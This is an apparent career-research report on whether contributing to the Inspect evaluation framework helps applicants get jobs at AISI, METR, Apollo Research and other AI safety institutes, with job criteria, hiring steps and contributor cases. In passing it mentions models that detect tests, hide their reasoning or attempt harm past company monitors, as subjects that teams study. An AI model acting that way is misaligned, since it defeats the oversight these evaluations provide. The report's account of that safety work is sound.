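Job advertisements are the best public evidence of what evaluation employers want. They may list public work as a requirement, list it as a bonus or not mention it, but they don't show how a recruiter weighs a particular application. They are also a better guide to future vacancies than to current ones. As of 23 November 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* careers page listed no open technical roles.

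### AISI's criteria differ between teams

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) Model Transparency team studies whether evaluations stay reliable when models can detect tests or hide their reasoning. In the team's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement, which closed on 7 June 2026, AISI required every applicant to have a track record of relevant, high-quality work. Applicants could show this through publications, blog posts or "other publicly visible contributions", so a well-documented evaluation in an applicant's own repository might count. For engineers, AISI also listed strong open-source contributions as "useful signal", especially those related to language models or AI safety, but did not expect them from everyone.

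Inspect appears in the same advertisement only as an example of a framework that a scientist might have used. Engineers needed experience that porting a single evaluation would not give them, such as building systems that support machine learning research and working with language models at scale.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not list open-source work among the selection criteria in its mid-2026 *Software Engineer* advertisement for the Core Technology team, even though that team builds Inspect and would seem the most likely to reward contributors. AISI selects on Python, production-quality code, speed, communication, teamwork and the ability to tackle hard problems. It may also consider experience in cloud infrastructure, cybersecurity or running machine learning systems. The advertisement mentions open-source work only among the duties, which include working with outside developers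 on features for Inspect and its plugins.

A merged change to Inspect could still help an applicant for this job by showing their Python and written communication skills. The applicant would have to point this out, because AISI does not promise separate credit for contributing.

Two of AISI's research teams advertised jobs with the same deadline, 30 September 2026, but wanted different track records. The Misuse Red Team tests the safeguards meant to stop people abusing AI models. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advertisement lists peer-reviewed publications at leading machine learning conferences or journals in its description of a good candidate. The Control Red Team tests the monitors that companies use to catch a model attempting harm. According to the AI Security Institute's *Control Red Team* advertisement, a first-author paper or a computer science degree is welcome but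 not required. That team also values evidence of independent research and good research write-ups in any medium, including blog posts.

AISI's Control Red Team and Misuse Red Team both name Inspect as an example of relevant experience, and the Control Red Team does so under its essential requirements. An engineer whose public work consists of evaluations and blog posts therefore has a better chance with the Control Red Team. However, AISI tells applicants to both teams that it doesn't expect one person to have everything on the list.

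Other teams at the AI Security Institute (AISI) don't ask for experience with Inspect or open-source work. The *Research Engineer* role in Societal Impacts, which closed on 21 June 2026, required the ability to write scalable Python code, experience in data engineering, machine learning or web development, and a demonstrable interest in how AI affects society.

### METR and Apollo Research

On 24 March, METR (2026) advertised for a Cloud Evals Infrastructure Engineer, mainly to run the cloud services behind Inspect and Hawk. It required expertise in Amazon's cloud services and at least eight years of professional experience with cloud infrastructure, so a year of contributing to Hawk would not qualify a newcomer. METR did not list open-source contributions even among the "nice to haves", although contributing to either project seems to be ideal preparation for the job.

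Two weeks earlier, METR had advertised for a Member of Technical Staff, mainly to improve and run its evaluations on new models. It wanted people who could lead large projects, work quickly and write maintainable code. The advertisement does not mention Inspect or open source, and it sets no minimum years of experience.

Apollo Research has been more explicit about Inspect. Apollo Research's *Evals Software Engineer* advertisement, which closed on 23 May 2025, required experience of writing production-quality Python. Applicants could demonstrate their wider engineering skill in several ways:

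- leading the development of a successful software product for a year or more;
- building a new company's technology from the start;
- gaining responsibility within a large organisation;
- writing or maintaining a popular open-source tool;
- having at least five years of professional experience.

Apollo presented these as examples and did not expect an applicant to have them all. A few merged pull requests in someone else's project would not obviously match any of them, but an Inspect extension that other researchers use would come closer.

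Apollo Research treated experience with Inspect as a bonus in two advertisements for research roles, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, which closed on 31 October 2025, and *Research Scientist/Engineer (Evaluations)*, dated 7 March 2026. It welcomed self-taught candidates and did not require a formal background or industry experience. The earlier advertisement did require experience of empirical research, including designing experiments and testing alternative explanations. An applicant who ports a benchmark does a little of this by investigating an unexpected score, but not by just getting the code to run.

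Around December 2025, Apollo also listed improvements to Inspect itself among the projects that a new *Backend Software Engineer (Research team)* might complete in the first six months. The role mostly involved internal tools for running and analysing evaluations. For this job, a substantial pull request to Inspect would be a sample of the work.

### Government institutes in other countries

CAISI, AISI's US counterpart within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advertised NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) from 3 to 23 February. The job included developing and running evaluations, but CAISI did not mention Inspect or open-source contributions. Applicants needed a year of specialised experience at a specified government grade or its equivalent. That experience had to include work on a team project and either technical research or building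 software.

CAISI counts unpaid and volunteer work towards this experience, which makes its rules unusually favourable to contributors in principle. However, a résumé can't exceed two pages, and to get any credit the applicant must give the dates of each piece of experience and the number of hours worked. A project's GitHub history records when someone changed the code but not how long they spent on it, so anyone who may apply should keep a record of their hours from the start.

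Another CAISI advertisement, for its Agent Security team, is closer to contributors' work. CAISI accepted three kinds of qualifying experience, one of which was expertise in building software that evaluates AI models. The others were machine learning research, such as attacks on models, and work on cybersecurity threats.

The institute has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). As of 30 September 2026, none of its teams was hiring, and it required employees to be US citizens.

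In *Ai safety engineer* (2025), Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources advertised for engineers to join the country's new AI Safety Institute. The advertisement ran until 18 January 2026. The department wanted people who had used test harnesses or automated evaluation pipelines, worked with logs and helped to diagnose faults. Contributors to Inspect Evals practise all these skills, but the department did not mention Inspect or open source. It suggested three years of industry, academic or equivalent experience for the ordinary role and five for the senior one.

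| Role | Date | Experience with Inspect | Public or open-source work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Model Transparency | June 2026 | Example under a requirement for scientists | Can meet a requirement; open source is a bonus for engineers |
| AISI, Core Technology | Mid-2026 | Not a criterion | Not a criterion |
| AISI, Misuse Red Team | September 2026 | Example of relevant experience | Peer-reviewed papers wanted |
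| AISI, Control Red Team | September 2026 | Example under a requirement | Independent research is a bonus |
| AISI, Societal Impacts | June 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| METR, cloud infrastructure | March 2026 | Part of the job, but not a criterion | Not a criterion |
| METR, Member of Technical Staff | March 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Apollo, evaluations software | May 2025 | Recommended preparation | A popular tool is one possible proof of skill |
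| Apollo, evaluations research | October 2025 | Bonus | Work samples optional |
| CAISI, Frontier Assessment | February 2026 | Not mentioned | Unpaid work counts as experience |
| Australian AI Safety Institute, engineer | January 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

### Tests and interviews

A good record may get an applicant past the first review, but these employers then run their own tests. For technical roles, the AI Security Institute asks for a CV and a short written statement. It then sets one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, and holds two to four interviews. The Model Transparency team listed six possible stages: an application review, a screening call, a technical assessment, a research interview, a behavioural interview and a final interview with senior leaders.

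Apollo's hiring process in 2025 began with a screening interview and a take-home test of two to two and a half hours. Three technical interviews followed, closely based on the job's work, and then a final interview with Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive. Apollo did not use the abstract coding puzzles common in software hiring. It advised applicants to prepare with practical projects, such as building agent evaluations in Inspect.

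Apollo does not publish its take-home test, so how much this preparation helps is partly guesswork. If the test asks for a small agent evaluation, an applicant who already knows how to set up the sandbox, tools and scorer can spend most of the two hours designing the task and reading the logs. Someone new to Inspect could spend half the time reading the documentation. The practice is just as useful if the applicant never submits the code, so it does not matter that Inspect Evals no longer accepts new ports.

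In a research interview, experience checking results may help more than knowing the framework. The Model Transparency team wants scientists who can find flawed arguments and "poke holes in safety claims". An applicant who has traced a low score to a broken tool or to a model's refusals has a concrete case to discuss. In the behavioural interview, they could describe a disagreement with a reviewer.

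In a general expression of interest first posted in January 2023, METR describes a hiring process of one to three work tests and one or two interviews, ideally followed by a trial of one to four weeks. It pays for tests that should take more than an hour. If METR still uses trials, candidates who already know Inspect should become productive sooner during them.

Applicants also need to be accurate about what they did and what an AI did. AISI lets applicants use AI to help with an application, but their examples must be true and come from their own experience. CAISI asks applicants to certify that they wrote their answers to its narrative questions without AI.

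### What happened to contributors

Anthony Duong, the Manifund grant recipient, has one of the most substantial public records of this kind, with 56 merged pull requests. *3 months full-time contributing software to Inspect* describes Duong's goals as improving Inspect, building "career capital" and finding out whether evaluation engineering was a good fit. The contributions included support for Gemini's computer-use feature, a way to edit scores and an adapter for evaluations written for another framework, Harbor. Meridian Labs based its Inspect Harbor package on Duong's Harbor work, and part of another package on a sandbox extension Duong had published independently.

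Hobbhahn funded the project with two grants of $10,000 through Manifund. When explaining the first, he praised Duong's earlier work on SAELens, Neuronpedia and SAEDashboard, open-source tools for AI safety research. He gave the second after a month of fast progress on Inspect. Because Hobbhahn heads an evaluation company, the grants are direct evidence that public code can impress an employer.

Duong worked for seven months, five of them unpaid. The $20,000 averaged less than $3,000 a month over that period. The target was about $15,000 a month, to replace an industry salary. Around March 2026, Duong asked for another $10,000 while looking for long-term funding. As of 19 November, Duong's Manifund account showed no third grant and no later update. No public source found so far shows whether Duong applied for evaluation jobs or got one.

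Matt Fisher is the clearest example of this route leading to a job. His volunteering at ASET turned into a paid contract in January 2025, and by autumn 2025 he was working there 20 to 30 hours a week. Before the contract, he had been the first employee of an education company, where he built the engineering team, and had taken several AI safety courses in 2023. It is unclear whether he stayed on when Generality Labs became the library's maintainer.

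ASET could judge Fisher on six months of working together. An outside employer who reads a pull request sees much less, so Fisher's experience is better evidence about volunteering for a team that is hiring than about listing merged code on a CV. The pre-approval rule and the apparent end of the cohorts have reduced the opportunity to volunteer this way.

The third case is a former iOS engineer who was trying out several possible careers. In early 2026, a group that builds animal welfare benchmarks asked the engineer to add MORU Bench, a test of moral reasoning under uncertainty, to Inspect Evals. It was the engineer's first project with the coding agent Claude Code, and it was finished within three weeks. Writing to a specification and testing thoroughly felt much like the old job, and the engineer found this the most promising fit of the projects tried so far. The engineer also suspected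 that creating an evaluation was one of the easier tasks in the field, and that maintaining a framework might be more interesting.

The engineer considered contributing more, but there is no public sign yet that they have a job in evaluations. Jay Bailey, who reviewed the port, said at the time that ASET was restructuring and that its hiring was uncertain. Even so, three weeks is a fairly short time to spend finding out whether the work suits someone.

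No public figures found so far show how many ASET volunteers later got evaluation jobs. Arcadia Impact's 2025 funding request describes six people on the project's staff and identifies only Fisher as a former volunteer. Bailey had moved from AISI to ASET. Another engineer, Alexander Putilin, was also contracting with Anthropic, but he had more than 12 years of technical experience, including at Facebook. In statements for the request, two other contributors praised the quick reviews and the chance to learn, but neither mentioned getting a job through the work.

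### What a contribution proves

These cases are a poor basis for estimating anyone's chances. Fisher is easy to find because ASET hired him and then described him to donors. A volunteer who merged two ports, applied for ten jobs and gave up would probably leave no public account of the outcome.

Contributors also differ from other applicants in ways that affect hiring. Fisher was already a veteran engineer, and Duong already maintained tools that safety researchers used, so either might have found evaluation work without contributing to Inspect.

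Suppose, for example, that employers hire 20% of experienced engineers and 5% of beginners, and ignore contributions. If 60 of 100 contributors are experienced and 40 are beginners, employers hire 12 of the experienced engineers and 2 of the beginners, or 14 people in all. If 20 of 100 non-contributors are experienced and 80 are beginners, employers hire 4 from each group, or 8 people in all. Contributors then get jobs at nearly twice the rate of non-contributors, although contributing made no difference. To measure the effect of contributing, someone would have to compare contributors with similar engineers who had not contributed, and include those who did not get a job.

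Contributions still have some effect. Hobbhahn's second grant followed a month of work on Inspect, and AISI includes public contributions in its written criteria. A public record probably matters most for people who lack other evidence of their ability, such as self-taught engineers or those who can't show an employer their previous company's code. Duong and Fisher had plenty of other evidence, so we can't learn much about this group from their cases.

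A port is particularly easy to hand to a coding agent, because the original paper and code describe what to build and the published score gives it a target. The former iOS engineer had built frameworks professionally, but an employer looking only at the finished port could not tell how much it depended on that experience. A simple port is therefore weaker proof of programming skill than it was a few years ago.

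Employers now want people who use agents well, though. The AI Security Institute required Model Transparency applicants to be able to build and supervise AI agents "while verifying and maintaining quality of work". In March 2026, Apollo advertised for an "AI power-user" who knows which model suits which task and when not to use AI. A port made with an agent can demonstrate this skill if the author shows how they supervised the agent and checked the result.

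Useful evidence would include the faults the author found in the agent's code, the tests that caught them, and any change in scores after the fix. Amanfu, who also rebuilt the heart-cell benchmark, published an account of porting scBench, a test of AI agents on single-cell biology data. It covers the scoring rules, the setup and findings from the logs, so a reader can judge decisions that would be hard to see in the code alone.

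An agent can help write such an account too, and may make the applicant seem to understand the work better than they do. An employer can check by asking in an interview why the applicant chose that scorer, or what they would do if the score suddenly doubled.
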